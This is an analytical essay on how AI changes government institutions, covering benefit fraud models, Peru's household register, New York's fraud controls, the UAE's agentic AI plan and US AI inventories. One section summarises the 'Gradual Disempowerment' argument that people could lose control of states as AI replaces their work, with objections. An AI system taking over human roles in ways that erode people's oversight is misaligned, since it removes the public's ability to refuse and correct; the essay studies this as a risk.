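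Appeal backlogs have many causes, so they should be read alongside the success rate. For example, the tribunal might once have received 1,000 appeals a month and upheld 300. If it now receives 1,550 and still upholds 300, the extra appeals are mostly weak, and AI-written claims are a likely reason. If it upholds 465, 165 more people a month are proving that the office was wrong. Either the office was already making those mistakes and people found it too hard to challenge them, or its first decisions have become worse. The record of minutes per review would help show which.

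## Conversion: existing rules and systems put to new purposes

Conversion, unlike drift, requires someone to redirect the rule. Hacker and colleagues define it as political actors turning institutions or policies towards purposes beyond their original intent, as American corporations did with the Sherman Act. To show that conversion has happened, a researcher first has to establish the original purpose. Statutes have a record of debates, but software may have only a contract and a privacy notice. If these give its purpose as "improving the integrity of payments", almost any later use would fit that description.

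AI systems are easy to put to new purposes because their output is general. A risk score is a number attached to a person, and an office that bought the score to decide whom to call can also use it to decide whose payments to stop. This requires no new software, and perhaps only a new line in the staff instructions.

### Function creep

Privacy scholars use a related term, "function creep", for the expansion of a system or technology beyond its original purposes. Hundreds of publications use the term every year, but nobody had examined the concept itself, according to *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021). Koops defines it more strictly, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a small extension, but together the steps produce a different activity. According to Tilburg University's *TILT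 seminar*, function creep differs from ordinary innovation because people have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change needs discussion.

Suppose a city installs cameras that read number plates to charge for parking. If the police start searching the records for stolen cars while the city still charges for parking, that is function creep in the common sense. If the city later abolishes parking charges but keeps the cameras for the police, it has converted the system. The first change can lead to the second without a clear boundary. Once police searches outnumber parking charges ten to one, the city will probably choose its next cameras to suit the police.

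Conversion can happen to any rule and can be as public as a court case, whereas function creep happens to a data system and, on Koops's definition, people barely notice it. Koops also treats "function creep" as a pejorative, but a conversion may be welcome, like the YMCA's change from a religious mission to a community organisation.

An essay published by the AI Now Institute argues, in reply to Koops, that scholars wrongly treat function creep as an exception, when it is "the modus operandi of algorithmic systems". The essay is right that anyone who holds data can find another use for it, so a legislature should expect reuse and set limits in advance. But the term "function creep" would stop being useful if it covered every reuse equally. For example, using parking records to plan road repairs also gives them a new function, but few drivers would object.

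### A thousand flags

The purpose of a fraud model depends heavily on what happens after it flags someone. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people who each receive $300 a week in unemployment benefits and have ten weeks left to claim, and it is wrong about 300 of them.

In the first arrangement, the office phones each flagged claimant. The calls take 20 minutes each, or 333 hours in total, including 100 hours with people who did nothing wrong. Payments continue until the office finishes the calls two weeks later. In the second arrangement, a flag stops the payment, and the claimant has to appeal. Suppose that 60 of the 300 honest people appeal and get their money after six weeks, and that the other 240 give up.

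| | Flag starts a phone call | Flag stops the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Cost of those errors | 100 hours of staff time | 60 people wait six weeks, and 240 lose $3,000 each |
| Paid to fraudulent claimants after the flag | $420,000 | Nothing |
| Errors the office learns about | 300 | 60 |
| Error rate in the office's records | 30% | 6% |

The $420,000 is a good reason to stop payments first, especially if organised criminals are behind the claims and the state is unlikely to recover the money. But the second arrangement makes the model look five times more accurate than it is, because the office learns only about the mistakes that people contest. It would record 940 stopped frauds worth $2.82 million, though about a quarter of that money would belong to honest claimants.

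Whether the move from making calls to stopping payments is conversion depends on the law. If the act already lets the office suspend a payment "where there is reason to doubt the claim", a manager can make the change under the existing text, converting a tool for starting enquiries into one for stopping payments. If the act requires an officer's decision first, the government has to remove that requirement, which is displacement. Michigan's unemployment fraud system and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against benefit recipients, both left claimants to bear the cost of the systems' errors.

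### Peru's household register

*AI drifting and converting emergency policies* (Gualdi and Ong, 2025) is the most direct application of the typology to AI so far. It uses Hacker and colleagues' account of drift and conversion to study SISFOH, the Peruvian government's household targeting system. SISFOH classes households as "not poor", "poor" or "very poor" from facts such as salary, electricity consumption, and whether they have a vehicle or private health insurance. By the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, several welfare programmes used this classification to decide who was eligible.

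When Peru went into lockdown, the government created a one-off payment of 380 soles (about $110) per household. It gave priority to urban households that SISFOH classed as poor or very poor and in which nobody had a public-sector job. Officials designed and delivered the payment in less than two weeks. Some ineligible households received it, and others in need got nothing. Peru's state auditor put the misallocations at nearly 10% of recipients. The government then added payments for self-employed workers, rural households and families, until coverage was almost universal.

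In late 2022, Gualdi and Ong interviewed three former ministers for development and social inclusion, a former deputy minister and two senior civil servants for 50 to 80 minutes each. They conclude that AI caused drift, because SISFOH was so central to welfare that officials resisted formally changing the policy, and conversion, because officials then used the system for the opposite of its original purpose. Gualdi and Ong call this "reverse targeting" and consider both of their propositions validated.

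The evidence for drift is reasonable. A family whose market stall had closed could still count as "not poor", because the categories described its life before the lockdown. But the drift was short, since the government responded with new payments during the same emergency. The 10% figure does not measure the drift, because some of the mistakes may have been in the register for years, and Gualdi and Ong give no error rate for SISFOH before the pandemic to compare it with.

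The evidence that AI caused the drift is weaker. One civil servant said that people in the public sector "were used to SISFOH, they had knowledge and expertise". This is evidence of habit, and a paper register used by several ministries could have produced the same resistance. With two weeks to pay millions of people, almost any government would have used the list it already had. Separating the effect of AI from the effects of habit and haste would take a comparison, perhaps with a country that paid its emergency benefits from a simpler register.

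Conversion has better support. The former deputy minister said that officials used SISFOH data to identify people who were not poor and pay some of them too. This fits the definition, because officials deliberately gave the system a new purpose while its categories stayed the same. However, a former minister said that to pay informal workers, officials started from the national identity registry, removed everyone who still had a formal job and paid the rest. That method doesn't need a poverty classification. That account also conflicts with Gualdi and Ong's view that further payments would have been impossible without the AI.

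Each later payment was also a new policy added alongside the older programmes, which makes it layering at the level of Peru's welfare system. Gualdi and Ong took only drift and conversion from the theory, so they had no category for layering.

It is also doubtful whether SISFOH is AI. Gualdi and Ong call it AI throughout, but they describe fixed criteria and filters and no method for learning from data. By their description it is fixed-rule automation, like the software that calculated Dutch student grants. Their study still shows how officials under pressure redirected an automated register, but it provides little evidence about systems that learn. Engineers might have retrained a learned model on lockdown data within weeks, or the auditor might have had more trouble finding its errors.

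### New York's fraud controls

New York's Department of Labor also adapted its benefits system in a hurry. Between April 2020 and March 2021 it made 218 million unemployment payments worth $76.3 billion, while criminals filed claims in stolen names. From February 2021 it sent some claimants to ID.me, a private identity-checking service. Staff had previously checked copies of identity documents by hand, which could take weeks. The department also worked with Google on "similarity engines" that block applications sharing details such as a driver's licence, and gave each application a confidence score based on signs of fraud, according to Route Fifty's *UI modernization, identity verification limit state fraud loss* (2023). The labour commissioner, Roberta Reardon, said in a statement published by the television station WGRZ that investigators were using "artificial intelligence".

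The emergency controls then became permanent. Dedyaev reports that the department built a new detection system into a four-year modernisation plan and extended the tool to the Excluded Workers Fund, which helped people who could not get unemployment benefits. He adds that, over the same period, the department could find fraud without proving intent, and claimants struggled to reach a live agent. In *Commissioner Reardon Budget Testimony*, Reardon (2026) told legislators that a new unemployment system would launch that year.

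Making an emergency measure permanent is not conversion if its purpose stays the same. The extension to the Excluded Workers Fund is function creep, as Dedyaev also classes it. Keeping the controls may also cause drift, because when fraud is rarer, a larger share of the claims that the same check flags are honest. Federal estimates put fraud in New York's regular unemployment programme at 17.59% in the year to March 2022 and 4.51% two years earlier. If a check caught 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones, 1,000 claims at the higher rate would produce about 158 correct flags and 41 wrong ones, so about one flagged person in five would be honest. If fraud returned to the lower rate, there would be about 41 correct flags and 48 wrong ones, so more than half of the people flagged would be honest.

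*Governor Hochul Announces Crackdown On Unemployment Insurance Fraud*, a press release from the governor reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet, provides some evidence of conversion. It describes an upgraded system that looks for people who worked while collecting benefits. They can explain a discrepancy before the department recovers the money. The pandemic controls had mainly targeted impostors, whereas someone who misreports a week's work is a genuine claimant and may have made a mistake. If the department turned the same tools from impostors to genuine claimants, it converted them, but "upgraded" could also mean that it bought or built different software.

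The department's main measure of success was the amount of fraud it had prevented, which Reardon put at over $36 billion. According to the State Comptroller's press release, reprinted as InsuranceNewsNet's *DiNapoli* (2022), the department could not document this figure when Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited the programme, and would not give auditors the data to make their own estimate. A department spokesperson gave Route Fifty a lower figure, saying the new controls had prevented $32.9 billion as of 15 November 2022, the day DiNapoli published the audit.

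A figure for prevented fraud is hard to check even when an agency cooperates. If the department blocks a claim worth $500 a week, it can count $10,000 by assuming that the claim would have run for twenty weeks, or $1,000 by assuming that staff would have caught it after two. The total may also include honest people who failed the identity check and gave up. Their number is unknown because the department did not record which applicants had difficulty with ID.me. The company had already reported in 2018 that older people, people on low incomes and recent migrants were at a particular disadvantage in proving their identity online.

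The department was much less forthcoming about the fraud it had failed to stop. The Empire Center, a think tank, says Reardon would not estimate the fraudulent payments when legislators asked about them. In March 2023 Reardon said the department had identified $4 billion of fraud in the $105 billion it paid out during the pandemic. The Comptroller had used the federal fraud rate to estimate losses of about $11 billion in a single year, and thought that was probably too low.

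Unemployment insurance exists to pay people who lose their jobs. If an agency presents withheld money as its main achievement, its managers have a reason to prefer settings that block more claims, and even wrongly blocked claims add to the total. This could gradually change the programme's purpose without any amendment to it, but New York has not published the data that would show whether this happened there.

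### Tax and health records in immigration enforcement

In 2025 the US government used tax records for immigration enforcement, a purpose far from the one for which people had supplied them. Federal law keeps tax returns confidential, but one exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) share some information with officers investigating crimes unrelated to tax. In April the IRS agreed to use this exception to help the immigration agency, which asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. In August the IRS supplied about 47,000.

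Federal judges disagreed about whether this was lawful. In May 2025 Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to block the agreement. In November Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the IRS's policy, partly because the exception requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address, and the IRS had not made sure that it did. This was an attempted conversion because the government was using a rule for individual criminal cases to locate people in bulk, without any change to the rule's wording. The court objected that the text was too exact to allow this.

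The health records came from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In June 2025 its federal administrators gave enrollees' data to the Department of Homeland Security, and a group of states sued. In August Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of those states' data for immigration enforcement, because the agencies had abandoned a long-standing policy without a reasoned explanation. After the agencies gave their reasons, he ruled in December that they could share basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical information. This is function creep in the usual sense, because Medicaid still uses the records to run health insurance. The lawsuit forced the government to acknowledge the new use.

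These rulings set the legal position at the start of 2026, but they were provisional and open to appeal, so they did not settle whether either use is lawful. Neither case depended on AI, since matching names to addresses is ordinary computing. But AI makes such records more useful to a new recipient because it can search and combine files that were once too large or messy for investigators to use. Immigrants may also respond by not filing tax returns or not enrolling their children in Medicaid, which would undermine the purposes for which the records were originally collected.

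### Noticing a conversion early

Performance measures can change before any rule does. If an agency bought a system to find people who needed help, and its budget requests begin to report the money saved, managers are probably already using the system differently. An agency may reasonably report both the money saved and the number of people found, so it is stronger evidence of a change if the agency stops reporting the number of people found.

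New recipients of the data are easier to document. They appear in data-sharing agreements, contract amendments and lists of user accounts, sometimes before the data moves. The IRS, for example, signed its agreement about four months before it sent the addresses. An auditor should ask what each recipient does with the data, because a statistics office and a police force may receive identical files and use them for different purposes.

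A change in the consequences of errors matters most to claimants. The simplest test is to count the flagged people who lose money before anyone contacts them. If that number rises from zero to several hundred, the system has a new role, even if its accuracy and the governing law are the same. Welfare advisers may notice this first, because their clients will arrive without money or an explanation.

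Changes to a model's threshold are the hardest to observe from outside. Suppose a regulation requires checks on claims with "a high score", and the office flags 1,000 people who score above 80, of whom 300 are honest. If someone lowers the threshold to 60, the office might flag 3,000 people, of whom 1,500 are honest. Five times as many honest people are now flagged, though the text of the regulation hasn't changed. The new threshold may be harmless if engineers have retrained the model and a score of 60 now means what 80 used to mean. An auditor can check this by comparing the number of people flagged and the error rate before and after the change, if the office keeps a dated log of who changed the threshold and why.

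## Displacement: old procedures and official roles replaced

Displacement, unlike conversion, replaces the old rule with a new one. A parliament can do this in an afternoon, or people can stop using the old arrangement over several years before anyone closes it.

Suppose a residence office decides 100,000 applications a year. The law lets people apply at a counter, where an officer decides, or through an app, where software decides. In the first year, 70,000 people use the counter. If counter use falls by a quarter every year, about 7,000 people will still apply there after eight years. A minister who then repeals the counter clause will meet little opposition, because 93% of applicants use the app. The remaining 7,000 probably include many people who can't use the app. Most of the displacement happened before the law changed, and in the early years an observer could not have told it apart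 from layering.

Legislators can also prepare the replacement in advance. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a fully automated decision, provided that another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Whenever lawmakers grant that permission, software can take over a decision that used to need an official. The exclusion of discretionary decisions fits Mahoney and Thelen's expectation that displacement goes with exact rules.

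### Losing a role without losing a job

Economists use "displacement" to mean workers losing their jobs to machines. This is distinct from a change in an institution's rules, and either can happen without the other.

A new law might have software issue the permits that twelve officers used to sign, while the ministry keeps all twelve on the same salary to answer questions. Nobody would lose a job, but no officer would decide permits any more. In a second office, applications might halve and the ministry might dismiss six of its twelve officers without changing the procedure. The first change should worry applicants more, because nobody in that office could notice when a rule fits a particular person badly. Unions will find the dismissals easier to campaign against.

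*AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on government jobs. It uses employment records for US federal agencies from early 2019 to late 2024 and fixed scores for how far AI could in principle perform or assist the tasks of each occupation. An agency's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by the number of employees in each occupation. When an agency's exposure rose by one standard deviation in a quarter, the share of routine jobs (administrative, clerical and blue-collar) fell by 1.42 percentage points, and the share of professional and technical jobs rose by 1.50 points. Pieroni and Rossello Roig call this reallocation rather than displacement.

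The study measures which occupations an agency employs, not whether it uses AI. Each occupation's exposure score is fixed, so an agency's exposure can change only when its mix of occupations changes. Suppose an agency has 60 clerks with a score of 0.4 and 40 analysts with a score of 0.8, which gives an average of 0.56. If it replaces ten clerks with ten analysts, the average rises to 0.60 and the share of routine jobs falls by ten points, even if no employee has used a language model. Some of the association therefore follows almost automatically from how exposure is calculated, although Pieroni and Rossello Roig took the job categories and the scores from separate sources to limit this. They make no causal claim. The result for experts turns negative when "expert" means the top quarter of earners, a group that includes many managers.

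Agencies also differed widely. The Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, shifted away from AI-exposed occupations, then partly shifted back. The data end before agentic AI was widely used, so they are better evidence of how federal workforces were already changing than of how AI will change them.

Pieroni and Rossello Roig also built a formal model of why agencies might reallocate staff instead of cutting them. An agency's director gains from a larger budget and better services, but automation does the director political harm, which grows faster the further automation spreads. Unions, professional bodies and civil liberties groups put pressure on the politicians above the director. Job protections push the agency towards AI that assists its staff. These forces protect jobs much better than procedures. In the permit office with twelve officers,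 the ministry respected every job protection but still took the decisions away from the officers.

### The Emirates' two-year plan

On 23 April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government would redesign its policies, processes and procedures around what AI can do, whereas governments usually buy AI tools to fit existing procedures.

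The government will assess ministers, directors general and whole agencies on how quickly they adopt the new standards, which gives ministers a personal reason to hurry. The prime minister also named quality of implementation as a measure, in a post quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, but speed is much easier to observe. A minister who spends six months testing an agent on old cases will look slow beside a colleague who launched one in six weeks, and errors by the colleague's agent may take a year to reach an appeal.

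The Cabinet changed some formal rules on the same day. It adopted a code for government services that replaces the separate approaches of federal bodies with a single model, and a policy that makes digital records the official source of core data. The code is displacement in the strict sense, though it replaces service standards and does not change the rules on who is entitled to what. The records policy may matter more to individuals, because an official now has less authority to rely on a paper certificate that conflicts with a database.

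On 18 May the Cabinet approved the first list of services to move, covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each ministry and federal body had to form a team led by its minister or head, and these teams set their own targets and indicators. The government would also train 80,000 federal employees. Two days later it launched its first four agents, which Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes mainly as help for staff. One supports purchasing teams, one helps check tax data, one finds information for customer service staff, and one manages IT services and assists technicians. Officials still make the purchases, audit taxes and answer customers, so by the typology's criteria the first agents are layering rather than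 displacement.

The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court then set themselves a higher target. Each aims to convert 75% of its services within two years and has created a prize for the best agents its staff build, according to TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. The ministry also wants to complete policies and legislation faster, so its plan affects the people who write rules as well as those who apply them. Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* reports that 50 federal entities had begun a 90-day sprint in which each would choose, design and start building its own agentic service.

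Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project, says in the TradeArabia report that agentic AI "does not replace people, it makes them more capable". But when he briefed the prime minister in May, the stated aim was models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently", according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). The two statements are compatible if the first is about jobs and the second about decisions. The government could keep and retrain all 80,000 employees and still transfer half of its operations from them to AI.

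Mira, the part of the plan that most resembles displacement, has not started operating. The government unveiled the assistant on 23 November. It will draw on information held by government bodies, prepare a person's documents and process the request. It will begin in March with services such as residence, identity documents and passport renewals, and officials want every government service on it by the end of 2027 (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). On 25 November, the Cabinet instructed all federal entities to connect their services to Mira and approved FedAI, a shared platform for building and running agents (Gulf News, 2026, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*). The first 17 technology partners joined FedAI that week (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*).

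Whether Mira displaces anything depends on whether other ways of reaching the government close. The headline of Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) calls it the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services. If "exclusive" means only that ministries will close their own apps, Mira replaces some software, but if service counters close too, it also replaces the officials people could talk to there.

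### What would count as half

The headline target is hard to check, because "half of sectors, services and operations" can mean very different amounts of change. Suppose a ministry runs 200 procedures and handles a million cases a year, with 20 procedures accounting for 800,000 cases and the other 180 sharing the rest equally. Moving 100 of the small procedures to agents would meet the 50% target but affect only 11% of cases, while moving the 20 large ones would affect 80% of cases but reach only a fifth of the target. A minister who wanted to meet the target quickly would start with the small procedures, which might also be safer.

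The government also has to decide which systems count as agentic. According to Al Hammadi, in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*, a self-assessment against technical and operational criteria will help to determine this. If the assessors work for the minister whose appraisal depends on the result, they will be tempted to count a chatbot with a form attached. The UAE's figures could then overstate how much displacement has taken place, misleading both critics and supporters of the programme.

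The Cabinet's November strategy adds a target of improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. An office that gets 95% of its cases right can't become 90% more accurate, so the target is presumably to cut errors by 90%, or from 50 per 1,000 cases to five in that office. To show that it had met the target, each ministry would need to know its error rate before it started using AI agents, and few governments know this.

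### Do weak vetoes explain it?

Mahoney and Thelen expect displacement where vetoes are weak and discretion is low. Vetoes are weak in the UAE. An electoral college chooses half of the Federal National Council's forty members, and the council can debate federal laws but cannot stop them. Workers may not form trade unions. The Cabinet can rewrite a federal procedure by resolution. A ministry that dislikes the plan has no coalition partner or court case to use as an excuse, and its minister's appraisal depends on cooperating.

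The second condition partly fits. Passport renewal, which follows exact rules, is among the first services due on Mira. Auditing a tax return needs more judgement, so the government has given auditors an AI assistant. This is roughly the division the theory predicts, but four agents and one announced platform are a small sample, and ordinary engineering caution would also explain the choice.

South Korea and the United States, where opponents have more power, offer some further support, since South Korea's free agents and the American site America.gov both leave older channels open. But weak vetoes only explain why nobody stopped the Emirati plan. Many governments face equally little opposition and have announced nothing similar. The UAE also had money, a national digital identity system and, by its own account, twenty years of moving services online. A better test would be to study a second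 government with weak vetoes and much less money, or an Emirati service where some group did have the power to object. The individual emirates may provide such a test, because each runs its own local services and the 50% target covers only the federal government.

The plan is harder to describe as gradual. The prime minister announced it and set a deadline, whereas the theory was developed around changes that nobody had announced. Streeck and Thelen distinguished the pace of a change from its result, and were interested in slow processes with large results. If the UAE meets its April 2028 target, the change would be large and fast, more like an ordinary reform than the House of Lords losing its hereditary members over a century.

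However, the announcement does not itself change any procedure. The services will move in phases through 2027, and each phase will affect the next. Once a ministry has moved its permits, fewer of its officers will remember how to issue one, which weakens the case for keeping people on the remaining services. The plan also builds on slower steps, such as the digital identity system, which the government introduced for other reasons. The decision seems abrupt, but its execution may still be gradual. If ministries miss the deadline, as is common in projects of this size, most of the change will be gradual.

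### An AI with a minister's title

Albania took the opposite route and started with the official title, giving ministerial rank in September 2025 to Diella, an AI system meant to fight corruption in public procurement. Pérez (2026) recounts in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* that Diella began as a chatbot that the state's information agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A year after the appointment, Prime Minister Edi Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

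Diella, Albania's virtual minister, would displace the old way of awarding contracts only if the law took the decision away from the officials who evaluate bids. If they still decide and Diella only checks documents or answers questions, Albania has added a layer to the old procedure without replacing it. The presidential decree on the new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he answers for it as he would have answered for a human minister's department. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Formally, the prime minister is, but that is not very useful to a company that has lost a tender.

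The people who build and run such a system may matter more than its rank. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that by Diella's first anniversary, investigators were examining whether the agency that developed it had taken part in rigging tenders. These are allegations about the agency's staff, but they show a weakness in the original idea. Even if corruptible officials no longer award contracts, other officials still choose the software, the data and the supplier.

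The UAE also gave an AI a place near the top of government when it launched an AI adviser to the Cabinet in September 2026, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026). The title of adviser implies less authority than that of minister, but if the 50% plan succeeds, Emirati AI agents without titles will replace far more official decisions than Diella has.

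### If the state no longer needs its people

Some researchers think replacing officials could change more than the quality of services. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebels. Applied to the state, their argument has six steps.

1. Large social systems, including states and economies, at present serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
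2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence become weaker.
4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI will pursue the same rewards more effectively.
5. States, economies and cultures affect one another, so a loss of influence in one spreads to the rest.
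6. If all of them move away from human interests together, people may lose their influence permanently, and in the worst case the resources they need to live.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. A government needs taxes, and most people pay them out of wages. It needs soldiers who will obey, clerks who will process the forms, and a public that mostly cooperates. Each of these groups can refuse or work slowly, and rulers have to take that into account even where nobody votes. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to miss because people have never seen a state without it.

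Some invented figures show how the dependence could shrink. A state collects €100 billion a year, €60 billion from taxes on wages and €40 billion from companies. AI then cuts the revenue from wages to €30 billion and raises the revenue from companies to €90 billion. The state now has €120 billion and could easily treat its citizens better than before. But wages supply only a quarter of its income, down from 60%, so a general strike threatens it much less and it has less need to look after people.

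The argument combines two of the typology's modes. Replacing the officials is displacement. The vote is subject to drift, because the electoral law stays the same while the conditions that gave voters extra weight disappear. The difference between roles and jobs matters most here, because a retrained official who only answers questions still draws a salary and pays tax but can no longer hold up an unlawful order by refusing to sign it.

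Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the online discussion of the paper in 2025 that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario seemed implausible if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intend, because people could then use their own systems to notice the danger and protect their interests. Kulveit and colleagues deny that aligning individual systems is enough. A benefits system that does exactly what the finance ministry intends is aligned with the ministry but may do nothing for a claimant. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit adds that people often pass the hard part of the problem to future AI systems or to another field, and then treat it as solved. Greenblatt's objection is still plausible where claimants have capable systems too. The flood of AI-written appeals that Schmitz and colleagues documented is an early, messy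 example of citizens using AI to push back.

Another objection is that displacement will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades because organisations and laws adapt slowly, and they think people will keep control meanwhile. Pieroni and Rossello Roig's model also implies slow change, because it includes job protections and rising political costs. The UAE is a counterexample, at least in intention, because the political cost there falls on ministers who adopt AI too slowly. Whether institutions slow AI adoption therefore depends on who has the power to slow it, and a country that relies on slow institutions for its safety should check that its own are slow for reasons that will last.

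Oil states complicate the second step. The UAE has no personal income tax and still provides its citizens with generous public services, so a government may look after people whose taxes it does not need. Norway also provides generous services, though it was a well-established democracy before it found oil. But Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies that get their income from AI will have as little reason to invest in people as many oil states have had. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that people can be comfortable without having influence, and that a government that doesn't need its people can stop being generous.

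The 2026 evidence fits either reading. The UAE is training 80,000 employees, so for now its government needs its workers to make the change. Neither the training figures nor the American workforce data show whether it will need them afterward, which is the important question. The early steps of the argument describe a real mechanism, but the last step is much weaker. It assumes that people who see their influence shrinking will not act while they still have enough of it, yet democracies have widened the vote and rebuilt public services before. The argument is most useful as a reason to watch who in an office can still refuse.

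### Warning signs

A repeal is easy to see, but slow displacement happens mostly before the repeal, so an auditor needs other signs as well.

| Sign | What to look for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repealed procedures | A law, regulation or manual drops an interview, a hearing or a signature | The step had no effect on decisions |
| Abolished posts | Posts with authority to decide disappear, or keep the title and lose the authority | The work itself has gone |
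| No manual fallback | Nobody could decide a case if the system failed tomorrow | Another office keeps trained staff |
| No named official | A final decision carries the name of a system or a department only | An official decided, and the letter is badly written |

Researchers studying a repeal should check its date as well as its text. If hardly anyone was using the old procedure by then, the change happened earlier, and they should look for the year when its use began to fall. A published repeal can also matter less than an instruction to staff. The Emirati plan will probably change far more internal procedures than laws, and few governments publish their internal procedures.

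Headcounts are a poor guide to abolished posts, as the permit office shows. Job descriptions are a better one. An auditor can compare the list of people authorised to refuse a claim this year with the list from three years ago. If it has shrunk from 200 names to 15 while the office employs as many people as before, the role has mostly disappeared without any reduction in staff.

Of the signs of displacement, the lack of a fallback most affects what a government can do later. Ministries sometimes keep a few experienced officers for difficult cases, but these officers are a fallback only if they could handle all the cases. Fifteen such officers in an office that receives 2,000 claims a day could spend about three minutes on each claim.

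The last sign of displacement can appear while every official post still exists. The UAE's April and May announcements make a minister or head responsible for the project in each federal body, but they don't make anyone responsible for individual decisions. If an AI agent wrongly refuses someone a residence permit, that person will need to know who can reverse the refusal that week. To check an office for this sign, one can take a hundred recent refusals at random and ask for the name of the person who could have decided each one differently.

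## Which mode best fits current deployments

The Italian mail sorter, the Peruvian household register and the Emirati plan fit different modes, but single cases can't show which mode is common. Several governments now publish lists of the AI they use, and the American list is long enough for a count of its entries to be useful.

### What the American inventory counts

US federal agencies must publish their uses of AI every year, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget combines the lists. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 for 2025. Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, reported 215 of these.

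Government Executive estimates that the number of disclosed federal AI uses grew 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) estimates 69% because it starts from a higher total for 2024. NASA's disclosed uses rose from 18 to 425. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had begun to list research projects and that its actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, the total would still have grown by about 1,000 uses.

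Many of the listed systems are not in use. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial reconstruction of the government's file, counts 1,040 deployed systems, 440 pilots, 1,479 that agencies had yet to deploy and 314 that they had retired. The other 338 entries have no stage listed, so at most about 38% of the systems are in operation. That is close to the 40% that the European Commission's project found and the 36% at Italy's welfare agency. Britain's register, with 125 records at the last count, is too small to compare.

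Benefits offices, where most research on officials' discretion began, hardly appear in the list. AI Analytics finds 758 science uses and only 56 for processing benefits. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting. Office assistants are also undercounted, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies report widely used commercial products in consolidated form. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. A chatbot used on that scale may take up no more of the list than a laboratory experiment with five users.

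The larger problem for identifying modes of change is that an inventory records additions. An agency makes an entry when it buys or builds something, but not when reviewers run out of time or staff stop holding an interview that the manual still requires. A count of entries will therefore make layering look more common than drift even if the two are equally common. It would help to add a field for the human step that each tool shortened or replaced.

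### Few waivers, narrow labels

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to protect people affected by high-impact AI systems through measures such as testing, independent review and a way to appeal, or else stop using the systems. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations (Langevin 2026, *Who Governs Government AI?*).

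Very few agencies report a waiver. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most lists don't mention waivers and that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies using one, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department doesn't class that tool as high-impact. Neither FedScoop nor Langevin gives a government-wide total, and Langevin lists the Department of Homeland Security's waivers as undisclosed.

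Agencies may not need waivers, because they can decide that a system is not high-impact. They did so for 110 uses that they had first presumed to be high-impact, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that 175 kept their high-risk label, 32 lost it, and eight gained it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Although most labels survived, the "principal basis" wording exempts systems where AI advises and an official signs the decision, which is the arrangement governments most often promise. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the wording may confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

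In August 2026 the federal personnel office extended this reasoning to hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably falls outside the stricter category.

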